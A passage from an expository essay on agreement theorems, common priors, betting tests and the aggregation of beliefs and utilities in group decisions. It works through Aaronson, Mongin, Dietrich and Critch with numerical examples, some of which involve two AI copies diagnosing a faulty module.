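Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that two agents can repeat the same conflicting probabilities for any number of rounds before suddenly agreeing. They later proved that any finite sequence of announcements could come from two rational agents with a common prior, as long as neither contradicts an announcement of 0 or 1. Persistent disagreement therefore does not prove that two agents have different priors. Agents who report the same number may also still revise it. In one of Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's examples, both agents announce 1/4 twice and then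 both move to 3/4.

An endless transcript of the probabilities two agents report to each other can prove that they lack a common prior. Di Tillio, Lehrer and Samet (2022), in *Monologues, dialogues, and common priors*, imagine listening to only one of the agents at each stage. If the agents have a common prior, the probabilities we hear should settle however we switch between them, as if they came from a single agent learning over time. If one agent reports 2/3 forever and the other 1/3, each sequence is consistent on its own, but a listener who alternates between the agents hears a sequence that never settles.

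### How many messages it takes

The number of states can be enormous, so a guarantee that the exchange will eventually end has little practical value. Scott Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) showed that approximate agreement is much quicker. For any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, after at most about 1/(δε²) messages, the agents' posteriors will be within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ under the common prior. For ε = δ = 0.1, this is about 1,000 messages, regardless of the number of states.

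The bound comes from tracking the average square of the agents' posteriors. Let a be the number that agent 1 announces, and b agent 2's posterior after hearing it. Over all the states in which agent 1 would announce a, the average of b is a. So over all states, the average of b² exceeds the average of a² by the average of (b − a)². If a and b differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, this increase is more than δε². Agent 2 then announces b, and if the agents' posteriors still differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, the average square rises by more than δε² again. The average square can't exceed 1, so this can happen at most 1/(δε²) times. With the two logs, the average square is 0.34 for copy 1's report and about 0.38 for copy 2's reply.

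It can be much harder to compute the right answer than to agree on one. Suppose two agents each hold a string of n random bits and want to estimate a random function of both strings. Aaronson notes that they would have to exchange on the order of n bits to estimate it to within 1/10. But the number of messages they need to agree with each other does not grow with n. Aaronson concludes that complexity is not a major barrier to agreement, so the question is again where differences in priors come from.

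### Agreement is not pooling

Suppose two agents each see one private random bit and estimate the probability that the two bits match. All four combinations of bits are equally likely. Whichever bit an agent sees, it gives probability 1/2 to the other bit being the same. Each agent's posterior is therefore 1/2 in every state, so both posteriors are common knowledge. Announcing them gives neither agent new information, but if the agents showed each other their bits, they would know whether the bits match.

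They can also agree on a high probability for something false. In the price war from the previous section, the two firms have equal costs with probability 0.8. Each firm knows only its own cost and, whether that cost is low or high, gives a probability of 0.8 that the other firm's cost is the same. The firms therefore agree in every state and learn nothing from each other, even though their costs differ in one case out of five. Lehrer and Samet (2011), in *Agreeing to agree*, use an example with the same structure, with two firms that each know only whether they themselves are profitable.

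Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis argued in 1982 that such cases are rare. If we picked the common prior at random, with probability 1 a single exchange would bring the agents to the posterior they would have reached by sharing all their evidence. Different evidence would almost always lead to different numbers, so each agent could infer the other's evidence from the number it announced. For example, suppose two 0s have probability 0.251, two 1s 0.249, and each mismatch 0.25. An agent who sees a 0 then announces about 0.501, and an agent who sees a 1 announces about 0.499. But if the agents round to whole percentages, both announce 50% and again learn nothing, so the result offers little reassurance about agents that communicate in round numbers.

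Agreement does bring accuracy if the agents' evidence has diminishing returns. Eric Neyman's doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), calls this condition rectangle substitutes. Roughly, each agent's evidence must be no more useful to someone who already has the other agent's evidence than to someone who doesn't, and this must stay true as the conversation rules out possibilities. The two logs meet the condition, because reading one raises the average squared posterior by 0.09 and then reading the other raises it by only 0.04 more. The matching bits don't, because the first bit adds nothing and the second adds 0.25. Neyman proves that under this condition, any protocol that brings the agents close enough to agreement also brings them close to the pooled answer. Aaronson's protocol does this with on the order of 1/ε³ bits, where ε now measures the remaining error.

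*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) extends the analysis to agents who tell each other which action they think is best, rather than how probable an event is. It finds that the value of agreement decays exponentially with the number of bits the agents would need to solve the problem directly, and that conditions such as rectangle substitutes keep that number below a constant. Agreement is therefore a good substitute for pooling information mainly on questions that take little communication to answer.

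### Nearly common knowledge

Real agents rarely have common knowledge in the strict sense, because messages can fail to arrive and senders may not know whether theirs arrived. *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (Pacuit and Yang, 2025) explains a weaker notion due to Dov Monderer and Dov Samet. An agent p-believes a fact if it gives that fact a probability of at least p, where p is a level of confidence rather than the prior. A fact is common p-belief if an event has occurred such that, whenever it occurs, everyone p-believes both that it has occurred and that the fact is true.

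Monderer and Samet showed in 1989 that a weaker form of Aumann's theorem still holds, and Zvika Neeman later refined it. If agents with a common prior have common p-belief of their posteriors for an event, those posteriors differ by at most 1 − p. With p = 0.95, for example, they differ by at most 0.05. As in Aumann's proof, each posterior is an average over a set of states. The two sets are no longer identical, but their overlap makes up at least a fraction p of each.

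Lipman's example reaches this limit exactly. When the state is L1 or H1, the owner considers L1, L2 and H1 possible, and so gives the event {L1, H1} probability 2/3. The buyer considers L1, H1 and H2 possible, and also gives it 2/3. The agents' posteriors are therefore common 2/3-belief, and they differ by 1/3. Since Lipman's construction extends to any finite number of levels, even a thousand levels of knowledge do not guarantee that agents are close to agreement, whereas common p-belief with p close to 1 does.

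### The betting test

Aumann's theorem implies that agents have no common prior if their posteriors for some event are common knowledge and different. But they may lack a common prior even if there is no such event. In the price war, we saw that no common prior fits the firms' beliefs if a low-cost firm 2 gives probability 0.9, rather than 0.8, to firm 1 having low costs. Yet both firms' posteriors are common knowledge only for events that are certain or impossible.

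Bets can detect what single events miss. Let the firms agree to these payments, which they will settle once both firms' costs are public:

| | Firm 2 low | Firm 2 high |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 low | Firm 1 pays 10 | Firm 2 pays 50 |
| Firm 1 high | Firm 2 pays 70 | Firm 1 pays 15 |

A low-cost firm 1 believes firm 2 has low costs with probability 0.8, so it expects to gain 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 10 = 2. A high-cost firm 1 puts that probability at 0.2, so it expects to gain 0.2 × 70 − 0.8 × 15 = 2. A low-cost firm 2 expects to gain 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 70 = 2, and a high-cost firm 2 expects to gain 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 50 = 2. Both firms therefore expect to gain 2 in every state, and this is common knowledge, even though one firm's gain is always the other's loss.

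No such bet is possible with a common prior. If firm 1 expected a gain in every state, its average gain under the prior would be positive. The same would be true of firm 2, but the two averages must add up to zero. With the original belief of 0.8, a low-cost firm 2 would expect to lose 6 on the bet above and would refuse it.

The converse, which is less obvious, holds in models with finitely many states: whenever there is no common prior, there is a bet that is commonly known to favor every party. Morris and Yossi Feinberg proved this independently, and for two agents it also follows from work by Bonanno and Nehring. *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets* (Samet 1998) gives a short geometric proof. Each agent's current beliefs are compatible with many priors. For example, firm 1's beliefs about firm 2 do not depend on how likely firm 1 was to have low costs, so its prior could have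 given that event any probability. The priors compatible with firm 1's beliefs form a line segment in the space of all probability distributions over the four states, and so do those compatible with firm 2's. A common prior is a point where the two segments meet. If they do not meet, a plane can separate them, and its coefficients give the stakes of a bet that both firms expect to gain from. The argument extends to more agents, with the bet becoming a set of payments that sums to zero.

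The converse also gives a common prior a meaning even if there was never a prior stage, which had been debated. Agents have a common prior exactly when they cannot all knowingly expect to profit from betting with each other, and this depends only on their present beliefs. Bonanno and Nehring express the same idea as agreement about every commonly known aspect of belief. In an example they take from Gul, no uncertain event has commonly known probabilities, but it is common knowledge that one agent expects a particular payment to be 0.11 and the other expects it to be 0.12. Both would be happy to trade that payment at a price of 0.115.

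*Common Priors and Markov Chains* (Samet, 1996) gives a test that needs no bets. It uses chains of expectations about some quantity, such as what firm 1 expects firm 2 to expect firm 1 to expect, and so on. Each chain settles on a number as it gets longer. If the meet has a single cell, a common prior exists exactly when, for every quantity, all the chains settle on the same number. In the original price war, every chain about the probability that both firms have low costs settles on 0.4. If a low-cost firm 2 has the belief of 0.9, the chains that start from firm 1's own probability settle on about 0.47, and those that start from firm 2's settle on about 0.50.

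To test for a common prior by looking for a bet, we need to know what each agent would believe in every state, including states that did not occur.

### Why private information gives no reason to trade

The economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey used similar reasoning in 1982 to prove that private information alone cannot make people trade. Suppose traders have a common prior and, before anyone receives private information (ex ante), have already made every deal that would benefit them all. If each then learns something private and someone proposes a new trade, it cannot be common knowledge that everyone prefers the trade to doing nothing.

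If so, everyone prefers it in every state of the relevant cell M of the meet. The traders could then have signed a contract ex ante to carry out the trade only if the state turned out to be in M. Averaging over each trader's cells within M, as in Aumann's proof, shows that everyone would have preferred this contract to no contract. This contradicts our assumption that no such deals were left. The argument applies to traders who dislike risk as well as to those who care only about average winnings.

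The two-log example shows how willingness to trade disappears. The posteriors are 0.8 and 0.2, so at even odds copy 1 would bet on module A and copy 2 would bet against it. On a stake of 1, each expects to win 0.6. But copy 1 wants this bet only if its log points to A. When copy 1 offers the bet, copy 2 learns that log 1 points to A, moves to 0.5 and no longer expects to gain. Lehrer and Samet point out that the process must always end this way, because each expression of willingness conveys information until the posteriors are common knowledge and therefore equal.

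Milgrom and Stokey's theorem still allows trade between people who have risks to share, and between people with different priors, such as the investors in Harrison and Kreps's model of speculation.

### Groups that are compatible only in pairs

It would be convenient if we could test a large group for a common prior by testing its members two at a time. *Topological Obstructions to Shared Priors* shows when this works. In one of its examples, three agents are trying to identify a metal, and each has narrowed down the possibilities differently:

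| | Probabilities |
|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Platinum 0.2, aluminum 0.5, iron 0.3 |
| Agent 2 | Iron 0.2, copper 0.5, bismuth 0.3 |
| Agent 3 | Bismuth 0.2, gold 0.5, platinum 0.3 |

Any two of the agents would agree if they pooled their evidence, because they have only one possibility in common. Agents 1 and 2, for example, would both conclude that the metal is iron. But a common prior for all three would have to make iron more probable than platinum, bismuth more probable than iron, and platinum more probable than bismuth, which is impossible.

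The paper represents each agent as a point. It joins two points if both agents give positive probability to the same possibility, and fills in the triangle between three points if all three agents give positive probability to the same possibility. The metal example produces an empty triangle. The main theorem is that pairwise compatibility guarantees a common prior exactly when the figure has no holes of this kind (its first cohomology vanishes). A fourth agent who considered platinum, iron and bismuth possible would fill the hole, but no probabilities for that agent would be compatible with each of the other three.

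The price war example has the same kind of gap. If we treat the four types of firm as four agents, the figure is a square with an empty middle. Any two types that overlap share only one state, so no two types can conflict, but no common prior is consistent with the beliefs that include 0.9.

Agents who all have accurate information about the same situation and give the true state positive probability have that state in common, so a hole cannot arise among them. In the metal example, no metal fits all three agents' evidence, so at least one of them must be mistaken. But a common prior also has to fit the beliefs agents would have had in other situations, and pairwise tests can miss a contradiction among those beliefs.

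### What agreement costs without a common prior

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) asks how much agents must communicate to agree if they start with different priors. The analysis, first circulated in 2025, treats AI alignment as a problem in which N agents, some human and some artificial, must approximately agree on M objectives, each of which depends on a state with up to D possible values. Nayebi measures the distance between two priors as the smallest total change in probabilities that would make them the same. If two copies start with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 for module A, this distance is 0.6, because they differ by 0.3 on each module.

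Nayebi's procedure has two stages. The agents exchange messages until some common prior fits all their current beliefs. This becomes easier as they learn more, because Hellman and Samet showed that every set of beliefs fits a common prior once the agents' information has the right structure. The agents then reason from that prior and use Aaronson's method. The total number of messages is at most on the order of

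MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

The first term is the communication needed to find a common prior, and it grows in proportion to D, the number of states. If a state specifies the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions, D is about 10³⁰. The second term, like Aaronson's original bound, does not depend on D. Nayebi also proves that some dependence on D is unavoidable for a broad class of methods that construct a common prior in this way and whose messages shift beliefs gradually. Any method needs on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits in the worst case. Nayebi concludes that people should try to agree on a short list of values for AI systems rather than on everything they care about.

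Even the upper bound may be too optimistic, because its proof assumes that as long as agents disagree, some message will soon give one of them new information. That assumption fails for the two copies that had read both logs and remained at 0.5 and 0.2, if they know each other's priors. Each can then predict exactly what the other will report, so no message rules out any state. They will never find a common prior that fits their beliefs, and they will remain 0.3 apart however many messages they exchange.

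## When a group of expected-utility maximizers is itself one

Agents who cannot resolve a disagreement by argument may still have to choose together. For example, the two copies whose probabilities remain at 0.5 and 0.2 after reading both logs must either shut module A down or leave it running. A group behaves as a single expected-utility maximizer if one probability distribution and one utility function account for all its choices. A group could meet this requirement by adopting any probabilities and utilities, even ones that every member rejects, so economists add the Pareto condition, which requires the group to prefer one option to another whenever all its members do. The two requirements are compatible if the members share their probabilities, but they usually conflict if the members differ in both probabilities and utilities.

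### Harsanyi's theorem

The basic result comes from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. It concerns choices between lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities that everyone accepts. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, state it with three premises. Each member ranks lotteries by expected utility, the group does so too, and the group satisfies the Pareto condition. The group's utility for an outcome x must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant:

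u(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x) + b.

Harsanyi used a version of the Pareto condition in which the group must be indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. That is enough to get a weighted sum, but some of the weights could be negative. We can take them all to be positive if the group must also prefer any option that at least one member prefers and no member opposes.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the proof with an example about fruit. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. A fair coin decides what they get, and the group compares two lotteries:

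| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | Apple for Ann, strawberry for Bob | Coconuts for both |
| Lottery 2 | Apple for Ann, coconut for Bob | Coconut for Ann, strawberry for Bob |

In both lotteries, Ann has a 50% chance of an apple and Bob has a 50% chance of a strawberry. Each of them is indifferent between the lotteries, so the group must be too. If we set the group's utility for two coconuts to zero, its utility for "apple and strawberry" must equal its utility for "apple and coconut" plus its utility for "coconut and strawberry". If Bob is certain to get a coconut, the group must rank lotteries over Ann's fruit as Ann does, so its utility is then Ann's utility times a constant. The same holds for Bob when Ann is certain to get a coconut. The group's utility for "apple and strawberry" is therefore a weighted sum of Ann's utility for the apple and Bob's for the strawberry.

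The proof relies on Ann and Bob agreeing about the coin. If Bob thought it would land heads 60% of the time, he would prefer lottery 1, and the Pareto condition would no longer make the group indifferent.

Harsanyi saw the theorem as support for utilitarianism. The economist Amartya Sen and others objected that the utilities in the theorem only represent choices between lotteries and need not measure anyone's welfare. That objection matters for ethics, but it does not affect whether a group can behave like one agent. The theorem does not determine which weights the group should use. The weights depend partly on the scale we choose for each member's utility, since doubling Ann's utilities and halving her weight leaves the group's preferences unchanged.

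### Why one factor has to match

Suppose now that two members have their own probabilities for two states, s and t. An option gives outcome x in state s and outcome y in state t. A weighted sum of the members' expected utilities for this option has four terms:

w₁p₁(s)u₁(x) + w₁p₁(t)u₁(y) + w₂p₂(s)u₂(x) + w₂p₂(t)u₂(y).

The expected utility of a single agent has only two terms, p(s)u(x) + p(t)u(y). As Mongin and Pivato show, there are two natural ways to get from four terms to two. If the members have the same probabilities p, we can factor those out and average the utilities:

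p(s)[w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x)] + p(t)[w₁u₁(y) + w₂u₂(y)].

If they have the same utilities u, we can factor those out and average the probabilities:

[w₁p₁(s) + w₂p₂(s)]u(x) + [w₁p₁(t) + w₂p₂(t)]u(y).

If the members differ in both beliefs and tastes, the terms have no common factor, because each member has more influence in the states that member considers likely. Suppose the members have equal weights of 0.5. Member 1 gives state s probability 0.8 and state t probability 0.2, and member 2 gives the reverse. Member 1 prefers x to y by one unit of utility, and member 2 prefers y to x by one unit. In state s, the weighted sum favors x by 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.3. In state t, it favors y by 0.3. Neither member's tastes depend on the state, but the group acts as if it liked x better in s and y better in t, which no single utility function over outcomes can represent.

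### The impossibility theorems

A group might try to avoid the problem by not using a weighted sum of expected utilities. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, considered procedures that form the group's probabilities from the members' probabilities alone, and its utilities from their utilities alone. They required the group to adopt any beliefs that all the members share, and never to choose an option if another would be better for some members and worse for none. They proved that a procedure meets these requirements only if it is dictatorial for beliefs, meaning that the group always adopts the probabilities of one particular member.

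Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reached a similar conclusion without relying on the separation of beliefs from utilities. Mongin assumed that the members and the group all satisfy Savage's axioms, so that each has definite probabilities and utilities. If the group must respect only unanimous strict preferences, one member must dictate the group's probabilities or its utilities. If the group must also side with any member whose preference nobody opposes, there is no solution.

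In Mongin and Pivato's version for two members, who must rank at least one pair of options the same way, the group can satisfy all the conditions only if the members have identical utilities or identical probabilities, as the algebra suggests. The proof begins like Harsanyi's, with the Pareto condition forcing the group to value options by a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities. This sum has the four terms that we could not reduce to two.

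Larger groups have a little more room, because Mongin's theorems assume that the members' probabilities, or their utilities, are independent in a technical sense. For example, suppose a group has four members, one for each combination of two probability distributions and two utility functions. With equal weights, the products add up neatly:

p₁u₁ + p₁u₂ + p₂u₁ + p₂u₂ = (p₁ + p₂)(u₁ + u₂).

This group is a single expected-utility maximizer even though its members differ in both respects. But the result depends on an exact balance and no longer holds if one of the four members leaves.

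Another way to avoid the impossibility is to let the group's utility depend on the state as well as the outcome. The group may then prefer x in state s and y in state t. Mongin shows in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* that this removes the impossibility but leaves the group's probabilities indeterminate, because of the difficulty Hanson raised about separating probability from utility. When Mongin added assumptions that determine the probabilities, versions of the impossibility returned.

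### Agreement for opposite reasons

According to Mongin, most economists who accept these theorems would give up the Pareto condition rather than let the group violate the axioms of rational choice. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) gives a more direct reason to drop the condition. Members may agree on an option only because their differences in belief and in utility cancel out, which Mongin calls spurious unanimity. In one of his examples, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its rich neighbor. Some hope it will sweep away their traditional way of life, and others want it because they are sure it won't. Mongin argues that a planner should not count this agreement as a reason to build the bridge, because people's reasons for wanting it conflict.

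Such cases are common. Suppose Ann and Bob want opposite outcomes, and Ann thinks an event is more likely than not while Bob thinks it is less likely than not. Both will then prefer getting Ann's favorite outcome if the event happens and Bob's if it doesn't to the reverse arrangement. In Savage's framework, where events can be divided as finely as we like, such an event exists whenever their probabilities differ at all.

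*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) introduced the best-known example, a duel. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) gives a version with three possible states: man 1 is stronger, man 2 is stronger, or the men are equally strong but man 2 has a superior weapon. Man 1 wins in the first state and man 2 wins in the other two. Both men assign utility 0 to not fighting.

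| | Man 1 | Man 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Utility if man 1 wins | 1 | 0 |
| Utility if man 2 wins | −5 | 1 |
| Probability that man 1 is stronger | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Probability that man 2 is stronger | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Probability that man 2 has a superior weapon | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Expected utility of the duel | 0.10 | 0.85 |

Both men want to fight, because each is 85% sure he will win. Suppose the group averages their utilities and probabilities with equal weights. Its utility is then 0.5 if man 1 wins and −2 if man 2 wins, and it gives each result a probability of 0.5. The duel is worth 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.75 to the group, so the group prefers no duel even though both men want one.

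In the original version, each man assigns utility 1 to winning and −5 to losing, so he wants to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6. If the men agreed on the probabilities, they could not both want to fight. Dietrich's second man doesn't mind dying, so both would want to fight if they agreed that man 1 had a 90% chance of winning. Under some beliefs, then, the duel is not bad for the group. The unanimity is spurious because the men assign probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15 to the same event.

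### Respecting agreement only where beliefs agree

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler restrict the Pareto condition to options for which all the members assign the same probabilities to every event that affects the outcome. The duel is not such an option, so the group may reject it. They prove that a group of this kind satisfies the restricted condition exactly when its utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of the members' probabilities, which is called linear pooling.

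The result for utilities follows from Harsanyi's theorem, because options with agreed probabilities work like Harsanyi's lotteries. The result for beliefs is more surprising, since the condition doesn't directly mention the group's beliefs. The proof starts from an event to which every member gives probability 1/2. Each member is indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't. The group must then be indifferent too, so it also gives the event probability 1/2. From this, Gilboa and colleagues show that the group's probability for any event is a weighted sum of the members' probabilities. The weights add up to 1, but further conditions are needed to rule out negative weights or a single member with all the weight.

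The obvious drawback is that the group sometimes overrules all its members. Gilboa and colleagues accept this and cite a similar judgment that the decision theorist Howard Raiffa made in 1968. Raiffa described experts who all prefer one option, although another is better according to their average utilities and average probabilities. He thought the averages were the better guide.

The restricted condition also still allows some agreements that rest on conflicting beliefs. In an example from Dietrich, everyone is confident that Brexit would harm the British economy. Some trust the government's advisers and think they predicted harm, while others distrust the advisers and think they denied it. This shared confidence still counts as sound agreement under the condition, which depends only on the final probability. Members may also reach the same probability from different private information.

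### Updating as a group

Another problem with linear pooling is that the result depends on whether the group averages before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose both men learn that man 2 does not have a superior weapon. Man 1's probability that he is stronger than man 2 rises to 0.85/0.90, or about 0.94, and man 2's probability that man 1 is stronger rises to 0.5. If the group averages these new probabilities, it gets 0.72. If it instead applies Bayes' rule to its earlier probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, it gets 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. The group favors a duel only if man 1's chance of winning is above 0.8, so it would favor one under the second method but not the first.

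A group that averages again after each piece of news cannot stick to its plans. Before the news, it would favor a plan to fight unless man 2 had a superior weapon. Once it learned that he had none, it would refuse to fight.

The group is also vulnerable to a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair by its stated probabilities but together guarantee a loss. Suppose the group pays 75 for a ticket that pays 90 if man 1 is stronger, with a refund if man 2 has a superior weapon. It also accepts a side bet that wins 4 if there is no superior weapon and loses 6 if there is. Both are fair by its original probabilities. If there is no superior weapon, the group averages the men's new probabilities, values the ticket at 65 and sells it for that price. It loses 10 on the ticket and wins 4 on the side bet, for a net loss of 6. If there is a superior weapon, the group gets its refund but still loses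 6 on the side bet.

Dietrich therefore requires that when everyone learns something, the group's new preferences must be its old preferences conditional on that information. He weakens the Pareto condition so that it applies only when the members share all their probabilities, not just those that affect the options in question. He also requires small changes in the members' preferences to have small effects on the group's. With three or more states and fixed individual utilities, exactly one family of rules meets these conditions. The group still takes a weighted sum of utilities, but it uses geometric pooling for beliefs. Its probability for a state s is proportional to

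p₁(s)^v₁ × p₂(s)^v₂ × … × pₙ(s)^vₙ,

where the weights v₁ to vₙ are not negative and add up to 1.

With two members and equal weights, this means multiplying the two probabilities for each state, taking the square root, and scaling the results so that they add up to 1. For the duel, the square roots are 0.357, 0.087 and 0.265, which scale to about 0.50, 0.12 and 0.37. When the men learn that there is no superior weapon, the group can drop the last state and scale up the other two, or it can pool the men's new probabilities. Both methods give a probability of 0.80 that man 1 is stronger. They agree because conditioning never changes the ratio between the probabilities of two remaining states, and in a geometric pool that ratio depends only on the members' ratios for the same two states.

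| How the group updates | Man 1 stronger, before | Value of duel, before | Man 1 stronger, after | Value of duel, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages afresh | 0.50 | −0.75 | 0.72 | −0.19 |
| Averages once, then uses Bayes' rule | 0.50 | −0.75 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Uses geometric pooling | 0.50 | −0.74 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

Geometric pooling has a serious drawback of its own: the result depends on how finely we divide the states. Suppose two members both give probability 0.5 to a fault in module A. For faults in the two parts of module B, one member gives probabilities of 0.49 and 0.01, and the other gives 0.01 and 0.49. The geometric means are 0.5, 0.07 and 0.07, so dividing by their sum gives the group a probability of 0.5/0.64, or about 0.78, for module A. Both members would refuse to pay 60 for a ticket that pays 100 if the fault is in A, but the group would buy it. If we treated module B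 as one state, the group's probability for A would be 0.5. A linear pool gives 0.5 in both cases.

Dietrich responds that an ideal agent would always use the same, most detailed list of states, so the question of merging states would not arise. In practice, people's own probabilities also change when someone points out new possibilities, and then linear pooling isn't stable either. This is a reasonable defense of geometric pooling as a model of an ideal group agent. It is less helpful for pooling real forecasts, because someone has to choose a list of states and the answer may depend on the choice. Geometric pooling also forces the group to give probability zero to any state that a member with positive weight considers impossible.

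### Letting influence follow prediction

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, keeps the full Pareto condition and gives up fixed weights instead. Critch imagines two players, such as countries or companies, who jointly build a machine to act for them. They have different utilities and different beliefs, and they choose the machine's policy before it observes anything. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for one player without being worse for the other, with each player judging by their own beliefs. Critch proves that a policy has this property exactly when there are starting weights w₁ and w₂ such that, at every step, the machine maximizes

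w₁ × P₁(observations) × E₁(u₁) + w₂ × P₂(observations) × E₂(u₂).

Here P₁(observations) is the probability that player 1's beliefs assigned to what the machine has observed so far, given its actions. E₁(u₁) is player 1's expected utility given those observations. The machine uses each player's own beliefs to judge what is good for that player. Over time, it gives more influence to the player whose beliefs better predicted its observations. If the players have the same beliefs, they always predict equally well, and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weights.

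*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates this with a robot that divides a cake between two people, also called Alice and Bob. Each gets utility 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the color, but Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27. If it always splits the cake, each gets only 20.

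No fixed weights can produce the better policy. If Alice's share of the weight is below 1/3, the robot always gives Bob the cake, and if it is above 2/3, the robot always gives it to Alice. In between, it always splits the cake. Letting the weights shift with the cake's color solves the problem. If the players start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's weight rises to 0.9 and Bob's falls to 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake is then worth 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 from splitting it.

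Critch describes this as settling a bet between the players. Like the bets between firms without a common prior, it looks good to both sides only because they disagree. Alice and Bob together expect 54 units of utility, but they will get 30 whatever the color. Splitting the cake would have given them 40, and a group that averaged their utilities and probabilities would split the cake. Their agreement to bet is what Mongin calls spurious unanimity, since they want opposite outcomes and believe opposite things about the color.

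The case for honoring it is mainly practical. Critch worries that countries unable to agree on a shared AI system will race to build separate ones, and each country is more likely to join a project that looks good in its own judgment. This reason is strong for parties who can walk away, but weaker for a group that already exists and wants to make good decisions. Even among willing parties, the loser of the bet has a reason to abandon the agreement, and Critch adds that players may gain by misreporting their beliefs.

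Whether the machine counts as a single expected-utility maximizer depends on what we allow as a state. Critch shows that its policy is optimal for one imaginary decision problem. In this problem, a hidden coin toss at the start selects one of the two players. The world then works as that player believes, and the machine's goal is to maximize that player's utility. Each player's starting weight is the probability that the toss selects them, and the machine updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. Described this way, the machine has one prior and one utility function. But the coin toss is a fiction that ties facts about the world to whose goals count. To an observer who sees only real outcomes, the machine's goals appear to change as evidence comes in.

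Critch assumes that the players have common knowledge of each other's beliefs and don't want to revise them further. If they had a common prior, their beliefs would already be the same by Aumann's theorem, and the players' influence would never shift. The result therefore matters for players with different priors. Players who disagree only because they have seen different evidence would do better to share it.

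### Carrying the weights forward

A linear pool shifts influence in the same way when the group conditions it on new evidence. Suppose the group starts with w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ and everyone learns that event E has happened. By Bayes' rule, the group's new probability for an event A is

[w₁p₁(A and E) + w₂p₂(A and E)] / [w₁p₁(E) + w₂p₂(E)].

Since p₁(A and E) equals p₁(E) × p₁(A given E), and likewise for member 2, this is a weighted average of the members' new probabilities for A. The new weights are proportional to w₁p₁(E) and w₂p₂(E), so each member's weight changes by the same factor as in Critch's formula.

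In the duel, man 1 gave probability 0.9 to there being no superior weapon and man 2 gave it 0.3, so their equal weights become 0.75 and 0.25. The group's new probability that man 1 is stronger is 0.75 × 0.944 + 0.25 × 0.5, or about 0.83, as Bayes' rule requires. Linear pooling led to a Dutch book earlier only because the group had reset its weights to 0.5 each.

To avoid resetting the weights, the group needs information that its members' current probabilities don't contain. Suppose two other men never considered a superior weapon possible and started at 0.94 and 0.5 with equal weights. They would have the same beliefs as the two duelists after the news, but their group should be at 0.72 rather than 0.83. No formula that uses only current beliefs can distinguish the two groups. This is why Dietrich finds that linear pooling violates Bayes' rule even if the weights can vary with the members'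 current preferences, unless one member has all the weight on beliefs. To combine linear pooling with Bayes' rule, a group has to store either its latest weights or both the original priors and everything it has learned since.

The remaining difference between the conditioned linear pool and Critch's rule is that the pool shifts only the weights on beliefs, while Critch's rule also shifts influence over the group's goals. If all members have the same utility function, both rules lead to the same choices. The group then satisfies the full Pareto condition, maximizes a single expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule.

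We can apply this to the copies that started with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 for a fault in module A, assuming they have the same utilities and equal starting weights. Their pooled probability is 0.35, just above the threshold of 1/3, so they shut the module down. If both then read the log that points to A, copy 1 moves to 0.8 and copy 2 to 0.5. Copy 1 had given this result a probability of 0.5 and copy 2 had given it 0.32, so copy 1's weight rises to 0.61 and the pooled probability becomes 0.68. A coordinator that gave the two new reports equal weight would get 0.65. If both copies then read the log that points to B, their weights return to 0.5 each and the pooled probability to 0.35. The copies still disagree about the module, but they can act as one expected-utility maximizer without a common prior as long as something keeps track of their weights.

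## Group choice when members hold private information

Copies that share a prior but have read different logs don't need a system of weights, because exchanging the logs would settle their disagreement. But the impossibility theorems take the members' current probabilities as given. If copy 1 gives an event a probability of 0.8 and copy 2 gives it 0.2, and their utilities also differ, Mongin's theorem applies whether they started from different priors or only read different logs. Members of real groups nearly always know different things, so the theorem seems to rule out almost any group acting as a single expected-utility maximizer. Economists have therefore looked for conditions that suit groups whose members have private information.

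### Unanimity that is not common knowledge

Suppose the two copies act for different owners, and each copy's utility is its owner's winnings. Log 1 points to module A and log 2 to module B. A bookmaker offers a bet in which copy 1 wins if the fault is in A and copy 2 wins if it is in B. The winner receives 1, the loser pays 1.2, and the bookmaker keeps the difference. Each copy thinks it has a 0.8 chance of winning, so it expects to gain 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.56. By the Pareto condition, the group should then prefer the bet to no bet. But the owners together lose 0.2 wherever the fault is, so a group that adds up their winnings should refuse.

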